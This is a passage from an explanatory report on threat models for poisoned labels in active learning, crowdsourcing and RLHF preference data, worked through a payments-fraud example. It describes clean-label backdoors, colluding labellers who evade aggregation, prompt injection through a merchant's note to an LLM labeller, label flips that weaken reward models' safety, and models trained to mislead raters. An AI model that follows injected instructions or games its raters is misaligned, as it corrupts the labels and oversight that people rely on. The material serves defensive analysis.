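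The tests used the image datasets ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The figures for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are averages in the harder setting.

| Dataset | Share of training images with the pattern | Rounds of retraining | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Under 0.1% | One in most tests | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 0.06% per round | 50 | 68% |
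| SVHN | About 0.4% per round | 50 | 48% |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall under the attack. In one ImageNet test, the attack worked better with 256 images in each of two rounds than with 512 in a single round. A learner that retrains every week therefore needs to limit what one outsider contributes over many weeks as well as in each week.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested the first two steps on a commercial service. In June 2020 they set up their own model as the victim on Amazon SageMaker, which sent images the model was uncertain about to MTurk workers for labelling. Of 1,000 images, 210 carried the pattern, all of which met the service's default rule for selection. Three workers labelled each image, and nobody warned them to expect an attack. The images with the pattern got the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time, while ordinary images got the correct label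 99.1% of the time. The researchers did not retrain a model on these labels, so the evidence for the last step comes from their simulations.

The attacker wanted the annotators to give the true label, although the attack has been described as misleading them. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a Rottweiler doesn't change the correct label. Vetting the annotators or hiring more of them would have produced the same labels, because the annotators were honest and right.

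Training the model to ignore small disturbances helped more. It cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from over 60% to 15.5% or 23.2%, depending on the strength of the pattern, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 90%. Filtering out unusual images is difficult in active learning because they are often the most useful ones to label.

### How much the acquisition function helps an attacker

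Backdoors also work against ordinary training, so a threat model should account for how much active learning adds to the danger. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty sampling with random selection under the same clean-label attack. A trained model was given a pool of new images that had been distorted until it misclassified them, and 10% of the pool was labelled over ten rounds. The attacker knew the model's architecture and parameters and could add a pattern to a small share of the pool, but could not change any labels.

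The results below are for CIFAR-10, with the pattern on 0.5% of the pool. Of the three uncertainty rules, margin measures the gap in probability between the two most likely classes, entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all classes, and least confidence uses only the probability of the most likely class.

| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
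| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The attacker's images made up 0.5% of the pool but about 4.5% of the labelled images when entropy was used to select them, compared with about 0.4% under random selection. A budget stated as a share of the pool can therefore understate an attacker's influence roughly tenfold. Much of the difference between the two selection methods came from tuning the images to look uncertain to the model. When the attacker added the pattern without tuning, entropy-based selection picked only 29.1% of the poisoned images.

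The highest success rate that Zhi and colleagues report is 94%, on SVHN with a 1% budget. This is weaker evidence about the effect of active learning, because the same attack succeeded 84% of the time under random selection. Random queries are therefore a weak defence when a few poisoned examples are enough. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the best result with the same budget was 35%, compared with 22% for random selection.

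Getting poisoned images selected is also not enough alone. In another test on SVHN, with a different kind of pattern, entropy selected every poisoned image, but the success rate was still only 10%. The rate would be about the same with no attack, because on average one image in ten already belongs to the target class.

The advantage over random selection disappeared when the attacker had to prepare the images on a different model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, however, succeeded without access to the victim model's internals. The most likely explanation is that their attacker could query the model hundreds of thousands of times, though the experiments differ in other ways too. Limiting queries may therefore help against an outsider, although it does nothing against a lying labeller. A merchant learns something from every refund that the company approves or holds, so the company should count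 those decisions as queries.

Zhi and colleagues simulated the oracle, which always gave the correct label. They assumed people would not notice the pattern but did not test this. The MTurk result makes the assumption plausible for some patterns, though not necessarily for this one.

Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, found that altering images after the learner had selected them consistently worked better than altering them beforehand, but noted that real attackers usually don't control the selected examples. The company should list an employee who can edit transactions on their way to the reviewers as a separate attacker, because that employee has this control and a merchant doesn't. Mendez achieved success rates above 95% on handwritten digits with 1% of the data poisoned, but more complex images and models were harder to attack.

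In all of these attacks the adversary supplies the inputs, so the company has to vet merchants rather than reviewers. It could cap each merchant at 20 of the week's 1,000 queries. The merchant with 1,000 doubtful transactions would then account for 2% of the labels instead of all of them, which is 200 labels over ten weeks. The cap fails if the merchant can open 50 accounts, as Bursztein's cap on spam reports fails against someone with many e-mail addresses.

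### Automated labellers that read what attackers write

When a program supplies the labels, an attacker may be able to work out in advance how it will answer. An old example is a mail provider that labels every message from a known spam address as spam. The labels are correct, but the spammer chooses what the messages say. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* notes that spammers can use this to distort the filter. Miller and colleagues describe an attack in which such messages contained many words common in ordinary mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked large numbers of legitimate messages, even when the attacker's messages made up 5% of the training data.

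Checking the labelling rule would find nothing wrong. The provider can instead keep a set of mail that it knows to be clean and correctly labelled, and reject any new batch that lowers the filter's accuracy on that set. This works only if the original training data were sound and the attacker's messages arrived later.

The model can also act as its own oracle. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues ran their test, SageMaker gave images the model's own label if the model was confident, and used them in the next round of training. An attacker could then submit images that make the model confident instead of unsure, and no person would see them. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it.

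A language model used as a labeller may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. Suppose the company has a model label refunds after reading the merchant's note on each one. A dishonest merchant could write a note falsely claiming that the bank had approved the refund, which might fool a human reviewer too. The merchant could also address the note to the model and tell it which label to give, an attack known as prompt injection. Confirming the supplier's identity and the exact version of the model would not prevent either attack.

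Using several automated labellers helps only if the same content doesn't mislead them all. The files that Lan and colleagues hid in harmless apps misled about 20 antivirus engines at once. The adversary in that attack was whoever prepared the app. For the fraud classifier, the threat model should list everything an automated labeller reads and who can write it. The company could withhold the merchant's note from the model and give it only records that the merchant can't edit, such as the original payment.

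### When the model writes what the raters judge

Developers train many language models on preference labels, which record which of two answers a person thinks is better. The model being trained usually produces those answers. Training reinforces whatever wins approval, including anything that makes a wrong answer look right, so it can produce answers that mislead honest raters even without an attacker or poisoned labels.

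Honest people can make the same mistake, as the crowd workers hired by Totakura and colleagues did on some news articles. Those articles were fixed in advance, but a model in training changes its answers in response to the ratings, so it can learn to produce more of the answers that raters misjudge.

Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. If the company asks 15 raters who judge independently and takes the majority, the label is wrong about 79% of the time. Adding honest raters makes the result worse because each is more likely to be wrong than right. Identity checks and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues would not correct this. The raters need a way to check the answer itself, such as a reliable source, a program they can run, or more time.

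## Setting trust across several oracles

Asking several reviewers about each transaction protects the payments company only if most of them are honest, or if the company has another way to tell which ones are honest. Different methods of combining their answers depend on different assumptions about the group, and some fail completely when an assumption is false. The threat model therefore has to describe the group as well as each reviewer.

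### What to record about the group

Five assumptions matter for a group of oracles.

| Assumption | What to state | Entry for the fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest share | The smallest share of honest oracles the company relies on | 16 of 20 |
| Honest errors | How often honest oracles err, and whether they err on the same examples | 10% of transactions, independently |
| Collusion | How many can coordinate, and how well | Up to four, with a shared plan and outside money |
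| Assignment | Who decides which oracle answers which query | A program run by the company, at random |
| Trusted oracle | Any oracle assumed to be honest, and how many queries it can answer | One in-house expert, 100 queries a week |

The collusion entry should include the distinctions that Jurca and Faltings (2009) draw in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*: how large the group is, whether its members can follow different strategies, and whether they can pay each other. Four reviewers who can only agree to answer "legitimate" every time are much easier to catch than four who can plan which of them will lie about which refund.

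Choosing who labels each item matters more in active learning than in ordinary labelling. *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources* points out that a learner with several annotators has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, and that some of the annotators may be malicious. If the learner favours annotators who have seemed reliable so far, a colluder who builds a good record will receive more queries.

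### Majority vote with four colluders

Suppose four of the 20 reviewers collude and answer every query wrongly. The 16 honest reviewers each err independently on 10% of transactions. For each transaction, a program draws three reviewers at random and uses their majority answer as the label. There are 1,140 possible groups of three.

| Colluders among the three | Share of transactions | Chance of a wrong majority | Wrong labels, as a share of all transactions |
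|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| One | 42.1% | 19% | 8.0% |
| Two or three | 8.8% | 100% | 8.8% |

About 18% of the labels are wrong, compared with 2.8% if all 20 reviewers are honest. The colluders hold the majority on only 8.8% of transactions. Most of the other wrong labels come from groups with one colluder, where a mistake by one honest reviewer is enough to make the majority wrong.

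The attacker in the fraud example would lie only about the 40 false refunds. About seven of them would then be labelled "legitimate", compared with about one if nobody colluded. With one answer per transaction instead of three, about eleven would be mislabelled, so voting helps, but the company has to pay for three times as many answers.

More answers reduce the colluders' influence, but how much the labels improve depends on whether honest reviewers make the same mistakes. For the last column below, we assume they all misjudge the same 10% of transactions. A coin toss settles ties.

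| Answers per transaction | Queries per reviewer each week | Wrong labels, no colluders | Wrong labels, four colluders, independent honest errors | Wrong labels, four colluders, shared honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 150 | 2.8% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 250 | 0.9% | 12% | 13% |
| 20 | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |

Whether honest errors are shared matters greatly with 20 answers but hardly at all with three, because with three the colluders cause most of the errors. The ten crowd workers all mislabelled the same 89 news articles, which suggests that real reviewers fall somewhere between the last two columns. A company that has measured only the average error rate can't tell which column applies.

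### When reviewers choose their own transactions

These figures depend on random assignment. Suppose instead that reviewers pick transactions from a shared list, as workers on many crowd platforms do, and that each transaction leaves the list after three answers. Two colluders can then get all 40 false refunds labelled "legitimate" by both answering every one, because the third reviewer can't outvote them. This takes 40 answers from each colluder. Under random assignment, only 1.6% of transactions would go to both of them, which is on average less than one of the 40 refunds.

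A skip button can have the same effect. If the program replaces every skipped transaction with a new one, a colluder can keep skipping until a refund appears. The company can limit skips, or count each one against the reviewer's weekly total so that skipping doesn't give the reviewer more refunds to label.

Random assignment also has to be out of the colluders' reach, since an engineer who controls it could send them every false refund.

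### Paying reviewers to agree

Some schemes pay reviewers more when their answers match a colleague's. Jurca and Faltings study such payments for customer reviews. In their example, customers rate a plumber, and a report earns money only if it matches another customer's: $1.54 for a matching "good" and $2.62 for a matching "bad". If the other customers are honest, a customer can expect to earn the most by being honest too. A satisfied customer, for instance, expects $1.34 for reporting "good" and $0.34 for "bad".

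But the customers can earn more by colluding. Three quarters of jobs go well in this example, so honest customers earn about $1.41 on average. If they all agree to report "bad" whatever happened, every report matches and each customer earns $2.62. In a fraud pool paid on the same principle, reviewers who agreed to mark everything "legitimate" would also match every time, and the fraud ring would get the labels it wants.

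Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each report with at least four others and paying more for matching all but one of them than for matching them all. Even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so perfect agreement is suspicious. They calculate payments that resist several kinds of collusion, but consider it clearly impossible to resist one party who controls every account. Outside money also limits what payments can do, since a bonus of a few dollars won't deter a reviewer who gets hundreds from a fraud ring.

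### Estimating reliability from agreement

Majority voting treats all reviewers as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene model, a widely used alternative, estimates how reliable each reviewer is and weights the answers accordingly, without knowing any true labels. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the version with two labels. Each reviewer has two unknown numbers: α, the probability of answering "fraud" when a transaction is fraudulent, and β, the probability of answering "legitimate" when it is legitimate. A further unknown, p, is the share of transactions that are fraudulent. The calculation works like this:

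1. Make a first guess at every label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Estimate p, and estimate each reviewer's α and β from how often the reviewer agrees with the guesses.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each transaction is fraudulent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Label a transaction "fraud" if its probability is above 50%.

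Step 3 uses Bayes' rule to update the odds of fraud, which start at p/(1 − p). Each answer of "fraud" multiplies them by that reviewer's α/(1 − β), and each answer of "legitimate" multiplies them by (1 − α)/β. Suppose fraudulent and legitimate transactions are equally common. Two reviewers who are right 60% of the time answer "fraud", and one who is right 95% of the time answers "legitimate". The odds of fraud are then (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, so the model labels the transaction legitimate even though two of the three reviewers answered "fraud".

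This works well against reviewers who always lie. Their estimated α and β are close to zero, so under the formula their answer of "legitimate" is strong evidence of fraud. Four such reviewers would therefore do little harm, as long as the first guess was mostly right.

If there are too many liars, the first guess is mostly wrong and the model treats the wrong group as reliable. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) tested eight ways of combining answers, including Dawid-Skene. When malicious workers always lied, the methods based on probability models resisted well at first, but their accuracy fell to zero once the malicious share passed 40% to 50%. On yes-or-no questions, zero accuracy means that every label is reversed, because the model has mistaken the liars for the honest workers.

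### How colluders earn a good record

A careful colluder answers most queries truthfully and lies only about those that matter to the attack. Suppose half of the week's 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, including the 40 false refunds. A colluder who lies about those refunds and answers everything else correctly has an α of 460/500, or 92%, and a β close to 100%. Suppose also that honest reviewers are right 75% of the time, about as often as the crowd workers who labelled news articles.

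When one colluder and two honest reviewers see a false refund, and the honest two correctly answer "fraud", the odds of fraud are (0.75/0.25)² × (0.08/1) = 0.72. That is a probability of 42%, so the model labels the refund "legitimate". Over half of the possible groups of three contain at least one of the four colluders. The model would pass about 23 of the 40 false refunds, whereas a majority vote would pass about 14.

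The real result could be worse, because the model scores reviewers against its own labels. Once it has labelled these fraudulent refunds "legitimate", it counts the colluders as right about them and the honest reviewers as wrong, which widens the gap in the next round. If the honest reviewers were right 90% of the time, two of them would outweigh one colluder. Weighting the answers would then produce the same labels as a majority vote, and about seven refunds would pass.

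Miao and colleagues automated this kind of disguise. Their attacker chooses the colluders' answers to maximise the number of labels that change, plus a bonus for raising the colluders' estimated α and β. The colluders agree with honest workers on items they have little chance of overturning, then use the resulting good record to influence items where the vote is close. The attacker knows how the system combines answers and can see the honest workers' labels.

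Tests of the attack added simulated colluders to real crowd data. In the most vulnerable dataset, 64 workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed the labels of nearly half the photographs, while colluders who always lied or answered at random changed few. Two colluders who gave 250 answers each, together under 3% of the total, changed the labels of more than 10% of the photographs.

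On a set of 1,000 tweets, the attack changed no more than about 2% of the labels, a far smaller share than for the photographs. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph. People also find it hard to tell a genuine smile from a posed one, so the votes on many photographs were probably close before the attack. A company should expect the most trouble on the transactions its honest reviewers find hardest, and uncertainty sampling may send reviewers many of those.

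Tahmasebian and colleagues measured accuracy against known answers rather than counting changed labels, which can overstate the damage from such an attack because some of the changes may correct mistakes. In one test, malicious workers lied about a chosen fifth of the items in a product-matching dataset and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid-Skene, one of the two most robust methods against constant lying, was among the worst against this attack and lost the most accuracy on the chosen items. The most robust methods were a neural network and a version of majority voting that penalises workers for unusual answers on disputed items.

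Overall accuracy generally rose as Tahmasebian and colleagues added malicious workers, because these workers correctly answered the items they weren't targeting. A company that tracked only average label quality would see it improve during the attack. The malicious workers didn't see anyone else's answers or know how the system combined them, so keeping the aggregation rule secret would not have stopped the attack.

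### Scores instead of labels

The company might ask reviewers for a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that average workers' numerical answers, giving more weight to workers who stay close to the consensus. One method calculates a worker's weight by dividing everyone's total distance from the consensus by that worker's own distance, then taking the logarithm.

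In one of their datasets, 38 workers scored the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. When malicious workers made up 10% of the total (four added workers), the average error rose to 93.69. The attack and its objective use squared distance, so this figure may also be squared. If it is, the typical score moved by about 10 points on the 200-point scale, and if not, by almost half the scale.

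Fang and colleagues propose two defences. One estimates how much each worker influences the result and removes suspicious workers. The other divides the workers who scored an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages. With ten workers in five groups of two, two colluders can corrupt at most two averages, so the median stays within the range of the honest groups' averages. Three colluders in separate groups could control the median. Both defences substantially reduced the error in their experiments, but the second depends on most groups being free of colluders.

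### Why agreement cannot identify an honest minority

If colluders outnumber honest reviewers, collecting more answers makes voting less accurate. When 14 of the 20 reviewers collude, they hold the majority in about 80% of groups of three, and they win every vote if all 20 answer. Steinhardt and colleagues show that no method can pick out the six honest reviewers from the answers alone.

Suppose ten reviewers are honest and ten collude. The honest reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of transactions. The colluders write a false list of fraudulent transactions, as long as the true one, and each answers from it with deliberate, independent mistakes at the same rate. The company sees two groups of ten reviewers, with the same level of agreement within each group.

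If the alternative list were the true one and the two groups swapped roles, the company would see exactly the same kind of data. Any method that picks the honest group in one case must pick the dishonest group in the other, so the company can only guess. More answers won't help, because they would fit both lists equally well.

With six honest reviewers out of 20, the colluders could form two false groups of six and have two people to spare. The company would then have three lists to choose from. In general, if the honest share is α, there can be at most 1/α separate groups as large as the honest one. (In this discussion α is a share of the reviewers, as it is in the papers, and not one reviewer's reliability.)

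A correct label from outside the group can break the tie. With three lists, the company can find a transaction on which two of them disagree and have its in-house expert label it. Each such label rules out at least one list, so two are enough to find the true one. Choosing transactions at random would take many more labels. If the lists differ only on the 40 false refunds, each one drawn from the week's 1,000 has a 4% chance of being useful, and the expert would need to label about 74 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false refund.

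Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles*, report results that may seem to contradict the symmetry argument. Their active learner models the oracles and the data together. On real datasets, it beat majority voting and GLAD (a model that estimates each labeller's ability and each item's difficulty) when weak and malicious oracles outnumbered genuine ones, even when none were genuine. When only a third were genuine, it performed as well as an ideal learner that always received correct labels.

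This is probably because an active learner has more to go on than the answers. It usually starts with some labelled data and sees the features of each example, so it can check which group's answers fit a sensible rule. These results are encouraging, but they are experimental and don't guarantee protection against other strategies. Colluders would be harder to expose this way if they chose a false rule that also fitted the data, such as "refunds from new merchants are legitimate".

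### When the manager rates a few items

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a manager's own ratings can be enough to find good items when most raters are dishonest. Raters score items between 0 and 1, and the manager wants to find the best ones, such as the top fifth. The same method would find the week's 200 most suspicious transactions if reviewers scored suspicion. An unknown share α of the raters is reliable. The rest can collude, see all earlier ratings and know exactly how reliable raters behave.

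The difficulty is that each rater sees only a small random selection of items, so two raters may have no items in common. The algorithm therefore looks for patterns in the whole table of raters and items:

1. Assign items to raters at random and collect the ratings. Most of the table stays empty.
2. For each rater, estimate which items that rater would put in the top fifth. Choose these selections to fit the ratings, but limit how many different patterns the table as a whole can contain. Reliable raters share one pattern, so this limit helps to fill the gaps in their rows.
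3. Have the manager rate some random items, and score each rater's estimated selection by how highly the manager rated the items in it.
4. Average the best-scoring selections, keeping as many as there should be reliable raters, and turn the average into one final list.

Mathematically, the limit in step 2 is a cap on the table's nuclear norm, which tends to be small when rows resemble one another. Every rater's selection must also be the same size. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

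The manager rates items only after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adjust their answers to the manager's. The company should have people rate in this order even if it uses a simpler method.

The theorem covers n raters and n items. Let β now stand for the share of items sought and ε for the tolerated loss in average quality. If each rater rates on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager rates on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²), then with 99% probability the average quality of the final list is at most ε below that of the true top items. Neither number of ratings grows with n. A weaker version of the guarantee holds even if the reliable raters are right only 60% of the time, as long as they make their errors independently.

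For an honest share of 0.3, the top fifth and a tolerance of 0.1, the expression for each rater is 1/(0.2 × 0.027 × 0.0001), or about 1.9 million ratings before constants. The manager's figure is about 2,600. When there are more items than raters, each rater's figure also grows with the number of items per rater. The fraud pool has 50 transactions per reviewer, so each reviewer's figure is about 93 million ratings, although there are only 1,000 transactions to rate.

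The theorem therefore proves that the task is possible and does not establish how many ratings to collect in practice. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per worker is probably higher than necessary, but they consider the manager's share close to the minimum.

The guarantee also concerns average quality. With a tolerance of 0.1, a list of 200 transactions can miss 20 frauds, and all 20 could be false refunds. An attacker who wanted half of the week's 40 refunds to escape detection could succeed without breaking the guarantee.

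### When honest labellers are perfect

A learner needs far fewer trusted answers if honest labellers never make mistakes. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a share α of a large crowd always labels correctly and that the rest may answer in any way. The goal is an accurate classifier, so not every example needs a correct label.

Suppose 70% of the crowd is perfect. A simple approach is to have enough people vote on each example that every label is correct. A standard bound shows that 124 answers per example are enough to get all 1,000 labels in a dataset right with 95% probability, and a million labels need about 210 each. The number of answers per example therefore keeps growing with the size of the dataset. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by training the classifier while they collect the labels. The number of answers per example is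 then constant on average, and each person labels only one example.

If the fraction α of the crowd that is perfect is less than one half, the algorithm also needs a trusted expert. It uses at most 2/α expert answers in total, which is six when α is 0.3, and about 1/α crowd answers per example. When α is close to one half, such as 0.4, one expert answer is enough.

A simplified version for the fraud pool shows why so few are needed. Suppose six of the 20 reviewers are perfect, the other 14 collude, and all 20 answer every transaction:

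1. Look for a transaction with at least six reviewers on each side. If there isn't one, every majority is right, because the six perfect reviewers always vote together and so are never in the minority.
2. If there is one, ask the expert about it and remove everyone who gave the wrong answer. This removes at least six colluders and no perfect reviewers.
3. Repeat. After two expert answers at most two colluders are left, too few to win a vote.

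The procedure fails when honest reviewers make mistakes. If each of the six mislabels 10% of transactions, they all give the right answer only 53% of the time, so they no longer always vote together. Each expert answer also has a 47% chance of removing at least one honest reviewer. The company would have to judge reviewers on many expert answers instead of one or two.

Awasthi and colleagues have a separate result for labellers who are good but not perfect. Suppose at least half of the labellers mislabel no more than a fraction ε of examples, and the rest mislabel at least 4ε. An algorithm can then identify exactly which ones are good with on the order of (1/ε) × log(n/δ) queries to each labeller, where n is the number of labellers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 20 labellers, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, that is about 60 queries each, ignoring constant factors.

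This would not catch the colluders in the fraud example. A reviewer who lies about the 40 false refunds and answers everything else correctly is wrong on only 4% of transactions, so with ε at 10% that reviewer counts as good.

Even with perfect reviewers, the company has to store each reviewer's name with every answer. If it discards the names and keeps one randomly chosen reviewer's answer per transaction, the learner faces the malicious classification noise described earlier, which it can tolerate with unlimited computing time. Awasthi and colleagues note that finding an efficient algorithm for this noise was a long-standing open problem, even for very simple classes of rules.

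### One trusted expert and a cheaper labeller

If the company trusts its in-house expert, it can save the expert's time by using the reviewers only where they are reliable. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies this arrangement. The strong labeller is accurate but expensive, like a physician, and the weak one is cheap but sometimes wrong, like a medical resident. The weak labeller's mistakes can occur on any example and need not be random.

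Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner trains a second model, called a difference classifier, to predict where the two labellers disagree. It sends an example to the strong labeller if it expects a disagreement and to the weak one if it doesn't. Missing a disagreement is much worse than wrongly predicting one, because it puts a false label in the training data rather than just wasting an expensive query. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed disagreements first, and only then minimise the number of queries to the strong labeller.

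The learner also trains the difference classifier only on examples to which the remaining candidate rules give different labels, since it never requests labels for the others. This takes fewer expert labels. The learner repeats the process in rounds and halves its error target each time.

If a suitable difference classifier exists, the final rule is almost as accurate as the best rule the learner could get using the expert alone. The saving depends on where the weak labeller errs. It is small if they are usually wrong about borderline examples, because the learner ends up sending those to the expert anyway.

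In the fraud system, the expert and the reviewers would both label a sample of transactions. The difference classifier could learn that their labels differ on refunds from new merchants, and send all 40 of those refunds to the expert. That would leave 60 of the expert's 100 weekly queries for further comparisons.

The proof assumes that the weak labeller's behaviour doesn't change. A colluder who knows which transactions the expert will also see can answer those truthfully and lie about the rest, so the difference classifier gets no examples of the lies. The company can prevent this by choosing the comparison sample at random after the reviewers have answered. But a colluder could still answer honestly for a month and then start lying, so the comparisons have to continue.

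*Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a difference classifier. At the start of each round, the algorithm tests the weak labeller on examples the learner is still unsure about to decide whether to use its labels. If so, it uses them provisionally, has the strong labeller check a random selection, and scales up the corrections. For example, if the strong labeller checks one transaction in ten, each error found counts as ten.

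If reviewers marked all 40 false refunds "legitimate", the expert would find about four of them, and the corrections would on average make up for all 40. The expert would have a 1.5% chance of finding none. Chen and colleagues prove that even a completely misleading weak labeller doesn't raise the order of magnitude of the number of expert queries, compared with a similar algorithm that ignores the weak labeller.

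Their analysis drops the difference classifier and assumes instead that the weak labeller's error rate is fairly even among the examples being tested. A colluder who lies about every false refund and nothing else violates this assumption as badly as possible. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the method still saved labels when they somewhat underestimated the unevenness. But they used handwritten digits with artificially corrupted images and labels, so the results are weak evidence about a labeller who targets one kind of example.

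### From assumption to guarantee

The table shows what the company can expect under each set of assumptions. The last column gives the most likely way those assumptions would fail in the fraud pool.

| What the company assumes | Method | What it can expect | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 honest, independent 10% errors, random assignment | Majority vote of three | About 18% of labels wrong if the other four always lie | Two colluders who can choose their transactions |
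| Honest majority; each reviewer's reliability is the same for every kind of fraud | Dawid-Skene | Good labels in tests where liars lied every time and made up well under 40% | Colluders who lie only about false refunds |
| Honest minority, no trusted oracle, nothing but the answers | Any | No guarantee | Colluders who agree on a false list |
| Honest share α with independent errors; the manager rates some items | Steinhardt and colleagues | A list of top items at most ε worse on average | Far too few reviewers, or lies confined to one kind of fraud |
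| Share α of a large crowd is perfect; an expert answers up to 2/α queries | Awasthi and colleagues | An accurate classifier at a constant cost per example | Honest reviewers who make mistakes |
| At least half err on no more than ε of examples, the rest on at least 4ε | Awasthi and colleagues | All the good reviewers identified, and none of the bad ones | A colluder who lies on only 4% of transactions |
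| Trusted expert; other labellers differ from the expert in a stable, predictable way | Zhang and Chaudhuri | Close to the accuracy of using the expert alone, often with fewer expert queries | A colluder who behaves well during comparisons |
| Trusted expert; other labellers' quality unknown but fairly even | Chen and colleagues | Similar accuracy, with no more than the usual order of expert queries | Lies concentrated on false refunds |

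## Applying the threat model to preference labels for language models

Suppose the payments company also trains a language model to answer its customers' questions. The model writes two answers to each question, and a rater picks the better one. The company collects 50,000 of these preference labels, 500 from each of 100 raters. A dishonest merchant wants the model to tell customers that they can't dispute a charge. The threat model needs the same fields as before, but a preference label carries less information than a fraud label and reaches the language model by a different route.

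### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the two usual training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

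P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of 2.2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 90%. Training fits the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty.

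Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without using a reward model. In theory, it has the same optimal solution as training with a reward model.

Either method can make the trained model strongly favour an answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred. Suppose 100 raters compare a correct answer about disputes with a wrong one, and 55 prefer the correct one. The scores then differ by 0.2. If the original model gave both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained model gives the correct answer 88% of the time. An attacker who flips ten of the 55 votes reduces that to 12%. If 90 raters had preferred the correct answer, the attacker would have to flip 45 votes to get the same result. Attackers therefore need to flip the fewest votes on questions that divide honest raters.

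Many comparisons also have no correct answer. When a fraud reviewer approves a false refund claim, the mistake may later show up in the company's losses. But when one reply is friendlier and the other shorter, either choice is defensible, so a dishonest rater can pass off a lie as a matter of taste. Gold questions work only where one reply is clearly worse.

The label is also a single bit, which doesn't show whether the rater cared about facts, tone or length. The reward model has to infer the reason, and then scores answers that no rater has seen. A few hundred labels can therefore affect every later conversation about disputes.

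### An annotator who can only flip choices

The weakest attacker in this literature sees the prompt and both answers but controls only which answer is labelled as preferred. Kusaka and colleagues consider this the most realistic case and ask how few labels such an attacker needs to flip.

In the simplest setting, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and the trained weights depend on the labels only through one total per feature. If length is the only feature, ten flips on pairs whose answers differ by 100 words change the total as much as 100 flips on pairs that differ by ten words. The attacker can therefore make the ten flips instead of the 100 and get the same reward model. Each further feature adds another total that the smaller set of flips has to match, so the method reduces the number of flips most when there are many more pairs than features.

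Kusaka and colleagues started from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. They then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect and trained three language models by DPO on each version of the labels. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Dataset | Pairs | Flips, original attack | Flips, reduced attack | Added length, original | Added length, reduced |
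|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | About 3,700 | 3,200–3,400 | 25–44% | 29–40% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | About 8,000 | 5,600–6,400 | 55–163% | 27–127% |

The method saved more on the larger dataset, but the reduced attack was also weaker there. It saved nothing on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

Longer answers are a mild harm. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested flips that damage safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, then flipped the labels on the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. They found these pairs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The table gives results for the smaller of their two reward models.

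| Labels flipped | Safety score, chosen flips | Safety score, random flips | Chat score, chosen flips | Chat score, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 84.1 |

Random flips lowered the chat score most, while chosen flips lowered the safety score most. A company that monitored only general chat quality would therefore notice careless raters sooner than it would notice an attacker. Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models, without training a language model on the corrupted scores, so the harm to a finished assistant could be larger or smaller.

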